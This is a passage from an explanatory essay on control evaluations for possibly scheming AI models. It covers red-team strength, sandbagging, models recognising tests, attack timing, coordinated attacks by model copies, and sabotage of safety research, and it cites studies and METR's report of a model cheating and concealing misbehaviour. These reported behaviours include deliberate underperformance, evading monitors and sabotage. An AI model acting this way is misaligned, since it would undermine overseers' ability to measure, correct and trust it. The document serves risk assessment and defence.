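American regulators of health risks faced this dispute in the 1980s. Nichols and Zeckhauser's *The Perils of Prudence* gives the example of an agency with two sets of assumptions, one giving a risk of 1 cancer case per 100,000 people and the other 1 per 10,000. It says most agencies would use the higher figure even if it was much less likely to be accurate. By the end of the decade, scientists were proposing to re-evaluate several chemicals, including arsenic and dioxin. All the proposals up to then had lowered the risk figures, generally by about a factor of ten, according to Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*.

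Pessimism compounds when an estimate multiplies several inputs together. Safety Case Forum points out that if an analyst makes each of three inputs to a radiation calculation ten times worse than the best estimate, the dose comes out 1,000 times too high. Analysts may not realise how cautious they have been. One nuclear operator's worst-case figures were about 200 times higher than its best estimates, and a review found that the best estimates were already conservative enough to use.

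Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so too much pessimism also hides the differences between options. Suppose three possible deployments have true risks of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and pessimistic assumptions multiply each by 100, up to the 100% limit. The estimates become 10%, 100% and 100%. All three look unacceptable, and the estimates no longer show that the second has one-fifth the risk of the third.

An assumption can also change the order of the options if it counts against some safeguards more than others. For example, one cheap safeguard is to have a second copy of the model check the first copy's work. If evaluators assume that the copies cooperate perfectly against them, the check will look worthless. Redwood Research thinks it probably works very well if the copies can't or don't cooperate in secret. Redwood recommends spending most of the effort on the conservative assumptions, then using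 judgement to give extra credit to safeguards like this one.

Unnecessary precautions also have drawbacks. Safety Case Forum describes a site that overestimated the radiation from nuclear fuel on a ramp and installed a system to keep the door locked whenever fuel was there. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the lock. In other cases, extra safety equipment can add to workers' radiation exposure, because they receive a dose while maintaining it.

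### What a bound saves

The main argument for a conservative figure is that a bound requires fewer facts than a best estimate. To make a best estimate, a developer would have to know how likely the model is to scheme, how much it knows about the safeguards, how well its copies cooperate and how often it would choose to attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, so developers and regulators could argue about each of these for a long time. A bound avoids these disputes by assuming the worst value for each.

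This also leaves less room for bad arguments. Redwood Research worries that if developers are allowed to argue that a model is too disorganised to attack well, some will deliberately mislead, and others will run several weak experiments and pick the one that happened to suggest the model was safe.

The worst value is sometimes unrealistic. In one study of how often a scheming model should attack, researchers needed a complicated calculation on specialised processors to find the best rate. Redwood Research calls it basically absurd to think a model could work this out in its head. It still defends assuming the best available strategy, because evaluators have to assume some strategy and it knows of no other choice nearly as principled.

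An upper bound on risk is most useful when it is low. If the bound is valid and below the acceptable risk, the developer doesn't need to know how much it overstates the risk. If the bound is above that level, the deployment may be dangerous or the assumptions may be too pessimistic. The developer then has to replace some of the worst-case values with measured ones, which is part of the work the bound was meant to avoid.

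Safety Case Forum gives an example of a conservative assumption that was checked too late. Specialists could not prove that radioactive packages in a store would stay intact if the ventilation failed, so the safety assessors assumed a leak. Several weeks of analysis led to a demand for another fan with a separate electricity supply and a backup generator. Nobody went back to the specialists until then. They had not modelled how much heat the packages would lose by conduction, and a more detailed calculation showed that no leak could reasonably occur.

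Conservative control evaluations still require some difficult judgements, such as which models are trustworthy enough to serve as monitors. Redwood Research has become less enthusiastic about conservative assumptions, partly for this reason and partly because it doubts that companies will accept such a demanding standard. Redwood thinks that if AI that surpasses human abilities arrives within five years, it is more likely than not that no leading company will follow a plan with clear evidence that it would keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year.

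## How strong must the red team be?

If all 300 of a red team's attacks fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 1%. That limit also applies to the deployed model only if the strength condition holds, which requires the red team's best attack to succeed at least as often as the model's best attack would against the same safeguards.

If the limit for the red team is 1% and the model's best attack works five times as often as the red team's, the limit for the model is 5%. More trials would not reveal this difference, because they measure only the red team. However, the red team can be worse than the model at skills such as mathematics and translation, as long as it is at least as good at getting past these particular safeguards.

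### Evidence that the red team is strong

Evaluators can't check the condition directly because they know only one of the two rates. A scheming model would not demonstrate its best attack on request, and waiting for it to attack in deployment would defeat the purpose of the test. Developers therefore have to argue from the red team's advantages over the model. Clymer and colleagues require the red team to be "sufficiently competitive". It will miss some routes to harm, but it must keep up with the model at finding and carrying out attacks.

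One advantage a red team has is time, since it can spend weeks on an attack that the model would have to devise in the middle of its work. Clymer and colleagues note that a deployed system can't put all its computing power into planning an escape, so it might produce superhuman work and still plan attacks less well than the red team. They are unsure how far this argument extends. It looks weaker if the developer runs thousands of copies, which together might have far more time to think than any team of people.

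The red team also has the advantages of privacy and inside knowledge of the safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes an exercise in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) in which a researcher playing the model got past existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had covered the researcher's private notes. A red team with such privacy may do better than the model could, but that error is on the safe side when the estimate is meant as an upper limit.

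The red team's most valuable advantage is perhaps its access to the model itself. The model can write the attacks while human experts supply the plan, discard bad attempts and correct mistakes. Together they should be at least as strong as the model alone, since the experts can always let the model act without them, but this holds only if the model does its best.

These arguments work only up to some level of capability. Clymer and colleagues think developers might be able to justify the red team's strength for moderately capable systems, but a system that produces superhuman work might also evade the safeguards with superhuman plans that the red team has not considered. They suggest testing the model's planning ability to rule this out, although Redwood Research doubts that testers can measure that ability.

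### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do and what testers got it to do. Trivial mistakes can make it very large. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a multiple-choice cybersecurity test on which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. The test limited each answer to five tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), but the service running the model rejected any limit below 16. All 2,189 questions produced error messages, and the scoring program extracted stray letters from them as answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

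An error in a control evaluation could make weak safeguards look strong. Suppose the model's best attack would succeed 5% of the time, but a poor setup cuts this to 0.5%. The red team would have a 22% chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts. If that happened, it would report an upper limit of 1%, a fifth of the true rate.

Many evaluations give the model a fixed allowance of tokens, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests what happens when the allowance grows. It also lets models submit answers repeatedly and condense their earlier work so that they can keep going. Larger allowances substantially improved results in several fields, including cybersecurity. Newer models scored higher at large allowances, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A red team that keeps the same allowance from one model to the next may therefore underestimate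 each new model by more than the last.

More computing doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a substantial increase in the token allowance barely changed one model's success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rises with spending, but unevenly across models. It also found that the highest scorer on a test of defensive security work used roughly a tenth as many tokens as some lower-scoring models. So evaluators can't just multiply a measured success rate by a standard correction.

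Evaluators can raise the token allowance until the success rate stops rising. Tokens are then no longer the obstacle, but the model may still lack a suitable tool or a good plan. Evaluators also need to treat repeated submissions carefully, because the red team may try as often as it likes while preparing an attack, but a failed try in the scored trial can set off an alarm.

### Deliberate underperformance

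A poor setup holds back a model even when it is trying, but a scheming model might not try at all, since every successful attack in the test gives the developer a reason to strengthen the safeguards. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". If the model plays the attacker, sandbagging directly reduces the number of successful attacks, which lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe.

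In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators would notice models underperforming on purpose. One team trained two of five models to underperform unless a hidden trigger appeared in their input. It left the other three at full strength but gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity.

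The testers classified one of the five models correctly. They rated all three ordinary models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging. They gave one of the real sandbaggers a 25% chance of sandbagging and concluded that it was the only model fit to deploy. That 70-billion-parameter model had learned to imitate one with 8 billion parameters, so its mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weak model. If it had played the attacker in a control evaluation, the red team would have measured the smaller model's skill rather than its own.

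The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The sandbagger they had missed improved so much after training on a single correct example of the task that they raised their rating to 96%. They had rightly suspected the other sandbagger in the first round, but now lowered their rating to 49%. It underperformed only on hacking challenges, and they ran out of time to train it on those. Overall, they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

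For a control evaluation, the training result matters more than the detection score, because evaluators don't need to know whether a model is sandbagging if they can bring out its full ability anyway. Training on one correct example of the task did this for both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the ordinary models too, which confused the testers but would not invalidate an upper limit.

However, the example has to come from the task itself, since training on other tasks did not remove the underperformance. In a control evaluation, a correct example is an attack that gets past the safeguards, so a red team whose attacks have all failed has no example to train the model on. The red team could switch off some of the safeguards and train the model on attacks that get past the rest, but the model might still hold back against the full set.

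Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to a trigger may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. They also had only ten models, including those in a trial round, and one team of testers, too few to estimate a detection rate. Clymer and colleagues list other ways training on examples can fail. The model may be able to do the task by a method the examples don't show, the examples may be too few or too similar, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training.

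### Recognising a test

A scheming model that can tell tests from real work can choose to hold back only in the tests. A slight cue may be enough to tell them apart. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, a small difference in formatting determined whether one of the models used its full ability on hacking challenges.

Suppose evaluators watch what a model does without telling it to attack. The model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, but attacks in the rest. If its attacks succeed 10% of the time, the evaluators will record a successful attack in only 1% of trials. Control evaluations avoid this error by instructing or training the model to attack, so that it has nothing to gain by looking innocent. But a model that knows it is playing the attacker also knows it is being tested, and it can deliberately attack badly.

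METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, under a confidentiality agreement and reported in June that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment. The model also broke rules and concealed misbehaviour, but in fairly obvious ways. This partly reassured METR, because a developer that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse. METR says it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary pre-deployment tests can't settle whether they have, because outsiders don't get enough access to the company's internal systems.

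### Eleven hours or 270

A developer that can't observe the model's best attack might at least compare the red team with a general measure of the model's ability, such as METR's widely used "time horizon". METR gives a model software tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The answer for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

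| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a whole day, so the two higher figures are longer than the longest task. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other test results, which OpenAI supplied.

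Suppose a developer argues that its red team is as able as the model because its experts spend a 40-hour week on each attack. Forty hours is well above a time horizon of 11.3 hours, but it is borderline at the top of that estimate's confidence interval and too short if the horizon is 71 hours. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on the scoring rule used to estimate the time horizon, which has nothing to do with the red team.

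METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure may also be wrong for control evaluations. METR uses it to measure whether the model can do the task as set, but a scheming model would be trying to get round restrictions, so some of the cheating is evidence of relevant skill. That doesn't make 270 hours the right figure, since a bug in a test environment may be far easier to exploit than a company's safeguards. Developers would need to measure separately how well the model attacks safeguards like theirs.

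### An estimate with an expiry date

Models also improve, so a red team that is strong enough for one model may be too weak for its successor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a red team is a match for any model with a time horizon of up to 40 hours, and that time horizons double every four months. The time until new models overtake the red team is then

4 months × log₂(40 / current time horizon)

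This gives about seven months starting from 11.3 hours, and a year starting from 5 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval. At 40 hours, the top of the interval, the time has already run out.

The red team can postpone the date by using better AI models itself, but only if it can trust them to try. A developer that keeps the same model can still be affected by the trend because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, the model may learn from its work, and its "scaffolding", the software through which it plans and uses tools, may improve. They suggest monitoring progress in scaffolding and withdrawing the model if it becomes dangerous. An estimate should therefore state which model version and tools it covers, and the date by which the red team must attack again.

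### Attack routes nobody found

A skilled red team can still overlook the route that the model would take. If two teams search separately, evaluators can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many routes both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release a first catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

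Suppose one team finds 12 attack routes and another finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The first team found 8 of the second team's 10 routes, so it seems to find about 80% of the routes that exist. If its 12 routes are 80% of the total, the total is 15:

total ≈ (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different routes, which leaves about one unfound. With numbers this small, the estimate depends heavily on the exact overlap. If the lists had shared 6 routes instead of 8, the estimated total would be 20, with four unfound.

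The calculation assumes that a route found by one team is no more likely than any other route to be found by the other team. In practice, some routes are more obvious than others. Suppose there are 30 routes, 10 obvious and 20 obscure, and that each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious route and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team finds 11 routes, and the lists share about 8.3. The formula gives a total of 14.6, almost the same as before, although about 16 routes have been missed by both teams.

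Both teams found the obvious routes, and under the formula, this overlap implies a thorough search. Littlewood and Strigini explain in the same way why different versions of a program fail on the same inputs. Routes that neither team could have thought of are a worse problem, because they don't affect any of the three counts. The estimate of 15 is therefore better read as a minimum, unless the teams divided the work, which would shrink the overlap and make the estimate too high. Recruiting teams with different backgrounds helps, but it won't remove blind spots that all human experts share.

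The result can replace the invented 10% chance of a missed attack in the earlier worst-case calculation. If the model were equally likely to use any of 15 routes and the red team had missed one, the chance of a missed attack would be 1 in 15, or 6.7%. Combining this with the 1% limit from the trials gives a worst-case success rate of 7.6%. If the red team had missed 16 routes out of 30, the rate would be about 54%.

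Even these figures are based on the assumption that the model picks a route at random instead of choosing the best one. A route that the red team overlooked may well be better than average, because the blue team probably overlooked it too and designed no safeguards to stop it.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have faced a version of this problem for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests their security with "force-on-force" exercises, in which mock attackers try to reach safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it that a real attack would damage the reactor core or spent fuel. The plant's normal guards stay on duty while a second group of guards fights the mock attackers with simulated weapons.

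A "design basis threat" sets the attackers' strength in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes this as the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel. The public version is *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It assumes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, know which equipment to target, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from someone inside the plant.

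Before an exercise, inspectors walk the site, run through attacks on a model of it, and design scenarios around its possible weaknesses. Members of the US Special Operations Command advise them. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 30 of the 33 exercises in 2025 as effective, one as marginal and two as ineffective. In the marginal exercise, the plant kept the attackers from destroying a complete set of targets but lost some of the equipment in that set.

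Results were once much worse. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (2026) that mock attackers had beaten 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998. Fewer defeats since then could mean better guards or weaker attackers, and we can't tell which from the count alone. Control evaluators have the same problem when their red team's success rate falls.

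The NRC addresses this problem by assessing the attackers separately. Its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* says that before September 2001 plant operators used mock attackers who often included guards from their own sites, which made the tests inconsistent. (Lyman says the NRC supplied the attackers in the earlier programme.) The attackers now train to NRC standards for fitness, tactics and marksmanship, and the military advisers independently assess their performance. A developer could likewise ask outside experts to judge its red team's attacks, including those that failed.

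This separation may not last. In *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memo signed by NRC secretary Safford, the commission told its staff to switch to observing a single exercise run by the plant itself after the current three-year cycle. Lyman objects that plants would have too many chances to tilt the exercise in their favour. Changes already under way give plants a larger part in designing scenarios. The NRC (2026) defends these changes as a better use of resources and says it keeps the power to review and approve the scenarios. AI developers that staff their own red teams have a similar conflict of interest, since a weaker attack gives them a better result.

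The nuclear exercises support a claim only about attacks of a specified strength. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* says that good security and regular exercises should prepare a plant for an attack "equivalent to the DBT", the design basis threat, but does not say the same about stronger attacks. Lyman notes, for example, that the NRC never required plants to defend against hijacked jets.

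An AI developer could also define a maximum threat, such as a model with a certain time horizon, and test its safeguards against a red team of that strength. But it would then have to show that the deployed model is below the maximum, whereas a regulator can decide which human attackers a plant must withstand. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that testers may have a poor idea of how strong a scheming model is. Once a model plans better than any person, nobody could fill the role of the military advisers, because nobody could tell its best attack from a mediocre one.

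*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes dealing with unforeseeable attacks by watching for new kinds of attack after deployment and revising the safety case when one appears. The paper is about people who use AI for cyberattacks, and defenders can often learn from the first victim of such an attack. The method offers less protection against a scheming model, whose first new attack could cause a catastrophe.

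## How long is the game, and how does the risk grow with it?

The red team's trials give a limit for one attempt, but a deployed model may have thousands of chances. The simplest way to extend the limit is to assume that the model can keep trying whatever happens. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, with an invented p of 0.2%, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is about 86%.

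Clymer and colleagues consider this formula for n separate groups of AI systems and reject it, partly because a developer who notices a failed attempt will react. They call the planned reaction a "response policy". In their deliberately extreme example, after one clear and competent attempt, the developer takes all its AI systems out of service until evaluators approve the safety case again. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the safeguards catch one.

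### The race between success and detection

Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds and c the probability that the safeguards catch it. The remaining attempts, a share of 1 − s − c, fail unnoticed. To succeed on its third attempt, for example, the model has to fail unnoticed twice and then succeed, which has probability (1 − s − c)² × s. Adding up these terms for the first k attempts gives

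P(success before a catch, within k attempts) = s/(s + c) × (1 − (1 − s − c)^k)

The game length, k, appears only in the second factor, which rises towards 1 as the model makes more attempts. The risk therefore cannot exceed the first factor, s/(s + c), however long the game lasts.

The same arithmetic applies in craps. A player whose first roll is a 4 keeps rolling until they roll another 4 and win, or roll a 7 and lose. Three of the 36 possible rolls make a 4 and six make a 7, so the player wins one time in three, no matter how many other numbers come up in between.

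If s is 0.2% and c is 20%, again invented figures, the model succeeds with probability 0.20% on a single attempt. Within five attempts it succeeds with probability 0.67%, the safeguards catch it with probability 67%, and in the remaining 32% of cases the game is still going. The ceiling is 0.2/20.2, or 0.99%. The table keeps s at 0.2% and varies the catch rate:

| Catch rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Ceiling |
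|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20% | 0.67% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 2% | 0.20% | 0.96% | 8.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 0.20% | 1.0% | 18% | 86% | 100% |

How much the game length matters depends on the catch rate. At 20%, the race lasts about five attempts on average, so a developer can use the ceiling for a deployment of any length with little loss of precision. At 2%, it lasts about 45 attempts. If the safeguards never catch anything, the developer can keep the risk down only by limiting how many attempts the model can make.

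### What a clean record supports

Evaluators don't know s, the chance that an attack succeeds, but they can bound it with trials. If no attack succeeds in 300 independent trials, the rule of three puts s at no more than about 1%. With a catch rate of 20%, the ceiling on risk for the whole deployment is then 1/21, or about 4.8%. Lowering that ceiling to 1% requires an s of no more than about 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 trials without a successful attack to show. If the catch rate is only 2%, the same 1% ceiling takes about 15,000 trials.

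These figures treat the catch rate as known, but evaluators have to estimate it from the same trials. They can avoid this by counting only the attempts that ended in a success or a catch and leaving out those that failed unnoticed. The ceiling is the share of the counted attempts that succeed. At a catch rate of 20%, 300 trials contain about 60 catches, and if there are no successes, the 95% upper limit on the ceiling is 4.9%.

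This calculation also shows that a record with no successful attacks may be weak evidence of safety. If only six of the 300 attempts set off an alarm and the other 294 failed unnoticed, the upper limit on the ceiling is 39%. The red team never succeeded, but it was caught so rarely that the trials provide little evidence about whether it would succeed before being caught.

### When the response comes late

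In the formula, the game ends as soon as the safeguards catch an attempt. In a real company, the model may keep running until someone has read the alarm, decided that it is serious and switched the model off.

Suppose the model can make 50 more attempts between the first detectable one and the response. Each still has a 0.2% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. Combined with the original 0.99%, this raises the ceiling to about 10%. Even five extra attempts would double the original ceiling to about 2%.

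Better detection barely reduces the risk from attempts made before the developer responds. If the safeguards caught every failed attempt, the upper bound on the risk would fall from 0.99% to 0.2% with an immediate response, but it would still be 9.7% if the model made 50 further attempts first. Responding faster would reduce the risk far more.

The added risk depends on how many attempts the model can make during the delay. A weekend without staff adds little risk if the model has one opportunity a month, but a great deal if it has one a minute. An evaluation that pauses after each attempt so that the judges can score it leaves out this risk, unless the evaluators measure the delay separately and include it in the calculation.

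### Odds that change during the game

The formula assumes that s and c stay the same from one attempt to the next. Balesni and colleagues, outlining a safety case for an AI agent that might tamper with training data, write that this requires the agent's capabilities not to increase significantly during deployment, and the automated monitoring, human review and shutdown process to all remain consistent and effective. They note that satisfying the assumptions in their outline is in many cases an open research problem.

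The odds may also change as the model learns. Clymer and colleagues point out that an attempt that fails unnoticed can reveal something about the safeguards, so later attempts may be better. If one unnoticed failure taught the model enough to raise s from 0.2% to 1% and lower c from 20% to 10%, its chance of eventually succeeding would be about 7.5% instead of 0.99%.

Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the attacking AI systems a conservative number of failed practice attempts before measuring their success rate. They don't say how many, but the formula gives a rough idea. If each failure has a 20% chance of being caught, a model has about a 1% chance of failing 20 times in a row unnoticed, so 20 practice attempts would cover nearly every case. If the chance is 2%, evaluators would need to allow about 200. These numbers are too low if practice makes the model harder to catch.

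Even if nothing changes during the game, the evaluators may be wrong about which odds apply. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the safeguards catch 20% of attempts and a 10% chance that they can't detect the model's chosen attack. The average catch rate is 18%, which would give a ceiling of 1.1%. But in the second case, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is 86%, so the true probability over a thousand attempts is about 9.5%. Averaging the catch rate understates the risk because a blind spot affects every attempt in the same deployment.

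Evaluators who distrust the formula can multiply the number of attempts by s. This gives an upper limit on the risk even if the attempts are related, as long as none has a chance of success above s. The limit works well for short games, giving 1% for five attempts where the formula gives 0.67%. For a thousand attempts it gives 200%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

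### Waiting for a favourable moment

A scheming model can choose which tasks to attack on. In another invented example, an attack has a 0.15% chance of success and a 20% chance of being caught on 99 of every 100 tasks, and a 5% chance of each on the hundredth. The averages are still close to 0.2% and 20%, so the ceiling would be about 1% for a model that attacked on random tasks, but 50% for one that waited for the tasks with better odds.

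The length of the deployment matters even if the model makes few attempts, because a longer deployment contains more good moments to attack. A thousand tasks would include about ten such moments, and a model that attacked only then would succeed before being caught about 33% of the time. Over ten thousand tasks, it would succeed 50% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to measure s and c at the moments a model would choose. If the red team identifies those moments, evaluators can stage one of them hundreds of times, even though it might occur only once in the real deployment.

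Delaying an attack can also make it more successful when every task looks alike. *Position* (2025) models a person who follows an AI system's answers while trusting it and otherwise relies on their own judgement. If the person is generally more accurate than the system, an attack is more successful when delayed until the final task. After an early attack, the person would stop trusting the system, so it would lose the chance to mislead them later.

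But a scheming model can wait too long. The developer may replace it or improve the safeguards, and the model may not know which task will be its last. To get a conservative estimate, evaluators ignore these problems and let the red team choose the best moment to act in hindsight. This makes the estimate more cautious, but evaluators should disclose it, since a real model would have to recognise the moment when it came.

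### Many copies at once

A developer may run thousands of copies of the same model, which could attack at the same time. Clymer and colleagues call this a "blitzkrieg", meant to achieve an unacceptable outcome before the developer can respond. If a thousand copies each made one attempt at s = 0.2% and c = 20%, the safeguards would catch about 200 of them. The chance that at least one copy succeeds would still be 86%, the same as if the safeguards caught nothing, because no catch comes early enough to stop the others.

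The 86% assumes that the copies succeed or fail independently, but copies of one model may well try the same attack and fail for the same reason. If their outcomes were identical, a thousand simultaneous attempts would have the same 0.2% chance of success as one. So assuming independence is cautious here, unlike in the red team's trials.

To attack simultaneously, the copies must know when to begin. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers monitor communication between AI systems and estimate the probability that many illicit messages get through. But the copies might not need messages. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) warns that systems built on the same underlying model may be able to coordinate "acausally", with each acting as it does because it expects the others to reason the same way.

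Coordinated attacks are hard to test directly. Clymer and colleagues say, for example, that training a thousand AI systems to seize control of a mock company together would be much harder than testing one system. Evaluators may have to measure s and c for single copies and then assume how many would attack together, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. With the same s and c, 50 copies attacking at once would succeed about 9.5% of the time.

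### When a catch does not end the game

The ceiling of 0.99% also relies on the developer stopping after the first catch. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls this a "catch-then-shut-down plan". *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, also from Redwood, considers it rather unlikely that companies would follow such a plan. A company might keep using a model it knows to be scheming because it thinks the alternatives are worse, or for no good reason.

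The probability of avoiding catastrophe then becomes a product:

P(safe) = P(catch before a success, with no earlier catches) × P(catch before a success, after one catch) × P(catch before a success, after two catches) × …

If nothing improved between catches, each round would carry the same 0.99% risk. A developer that stopped only after the tenth catch would run a total risk of about 9.5%, and one that stopped after the thirtieth about 26%.

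Redwood Research expects the later rounds to be safer, because the developer learns how the model attacks from each attempt it catches. It guesses that carrying on would bring only "1-5x more risk" than the developer had already run before the first catch. In the example above, that would keep the total to a few per cent. The guess is based on judgement and some preliminary experiments, and it could be wrong depending on how the model reacts. The model may attack very rarely if it doesn't know it has been caught, but more often if it finds out. Redwood still considers deploying a known schemer highly risky and justified only in desperate circumstances.

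A safety case can avoid predicting all this by covering the deployment only until the model is first caught. The developer promises to stop the deployment when that happens, and any plan to resume it needs a new safety case that treats the model's scheming as established. The 0.99% is then a fair figure, but only for the first game and only if the developer keeps its promise.

### Harm that builds up gradually

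*Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes concentrated threats, where a few subversive actions cause a catastrophe, from diffuse threats, where the behaviour is catastrophic only if repeated over time. A model that copies its own weights out of the company is a concentrated threat, while one that quietly does poor safety research for a year is a diffuse threat. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* puts most security breaches in the concentrated group and most other threats in the diffuse one.

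The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes the research threat, in which an AI system working as a research assistant inside an AI company sabotages safety work and so increases the risk from current and future models. No single flawed experiment would count as a catastrophe, so s is close to zero for each one, and the formula gives almost no risk. But the damage may appear only when the company relies on the research to deploy a later model, long after the assistant's deployment has ended.

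It is also unclear what would count as catching sabotage, because sabotage can look like an honest mistake. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether auditors could tell the difference. One human expert played the saboteur, and 25 auditors with AI assistance spent up to 90 minutes on each project, some honest and some sabotaged. When an audit of a sabotaged project was compared with an audit of an honest one, the sabotaged project had the higher suspicion score only 59% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The auditors fully identified the specific sabotage in 17% of cases. The best AI auditors probably did better, and the strongest fully identified it in 32%.

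At one threshold, the human auditors flagged 51% of the audits of sabotaged projects, but also 31% of the audits of honest ones. A company that shut down its model after every flag would soon shut down an honest one, so these flags are too unreliable to end the game, and putting c = 51% into the formula would make the safeguards look better than they are. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of those flagged at a similar threshold would be real sabotage. A real model might be easier to catch than the saboteur, who had the unusual advantage of knowing the honest result of each experiment beforehand.

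Gradual harm gives the developer more chances to notice. Redwood Research's *Notes on handling non-concentrated failures with AI control* treats the probability that a model escapes detection as the product of its chances of getting away with each error. A model with a 99% chance each time gets through 100 errors undetected about 37% of the time, and 300 errors only about 5% of the time. But Redwood Research points out that the evidence may become clear too late. If 100 errors were enough to mislead the company, catching the model at the 200th would not help.

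*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* compares the number of bad actions expected during a deployment with Z, the number needed for successful sabotage. This comparison is one way to get a probability of sabotage. Suppose a model takes 10,000 actions and Z is 100. If 0.5% of its actions are bad, it will take about 50 bad actions, and the chance of reaching 100 is negligible. If 1% are bad, the chance is about even. A small error in the measured rate can therefore change the probability greatly, and there is no established way to determine Z. The count also has to include every copy of the model and every period of deployment that could contribute to the same sabotage.

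Terekhov and colleagues propose a different measure, the average quality of the work. The red team tries to make the model's work as bad as possible while keeping it good in the eyes of the blue team's scorer. A better-informed scorer then judges its quality. In their tests on experiment proposals, only the better-informed scorer can read the published paper that the research question came from. With this measure, the evaluators don't have to decide which proposals were attempts at sabotage or whether a particular flaw was deliberate.

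Estimating an average also takes far fewer trials than estimating the probability of a rare event. Suppose honest proposals score an average of 70 out of 100 and the red team's average 60, with a standard deviation of 15 points in each group. With 300 proposals in each group, the evaluators could estimate the 10-point difference to within about 2.4 points. They could then multiply the loss per proposal by the number of proposals the company would use before it noticed the decline, so the estimate would again depend on the length of the game and the delay in detection.

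But the product is an amount of lost quality, so someone still has to say how much would lead to a catastrophe. An average can also hide sabotage of the most important work. If a model ruins one project in a hundred and does the rest properly, average quality falls by only about 1%, even if the company was relying on that project to decide whether its next model was safe. Evaluators could give important projects more weight, but they would have to know in advance which ones those were. If everything depends on one project, the harm is concentrated again, and the s and c that matter are the ones for that project.

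## How far can a test result be carried over to deployment?

A red team attacks a sample of tasks in a copy of a workplace, using one version of a model. The developer wants to know about far more tasks, in the real workplace, and often about the model's next version as well. These are three separate extrapolations, and any of them can fail while the others hold. For example, even a huge sample of tasks doesn't make up for a poor copy of the workplace.

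### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Counting failures gives little information about failures much rarer than one in the number of trials. Researchers can learn more from the same trials by measuring how close each one came to failure. Hydrologists similarly use a few decades of yearly high-water marks to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. They rely on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples tend towards one of three types of distribution. If they know the type, they can fit it to the highest values seen so far and extrapolate to higher ones.

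*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. A model can answer the same query in different ways, so each query has an "elicitation probability", the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million looks safe if testers ask it once. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

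Their "Gumbel-tail method", named after one of the three distributions, turns each elicitation probability p into a score:

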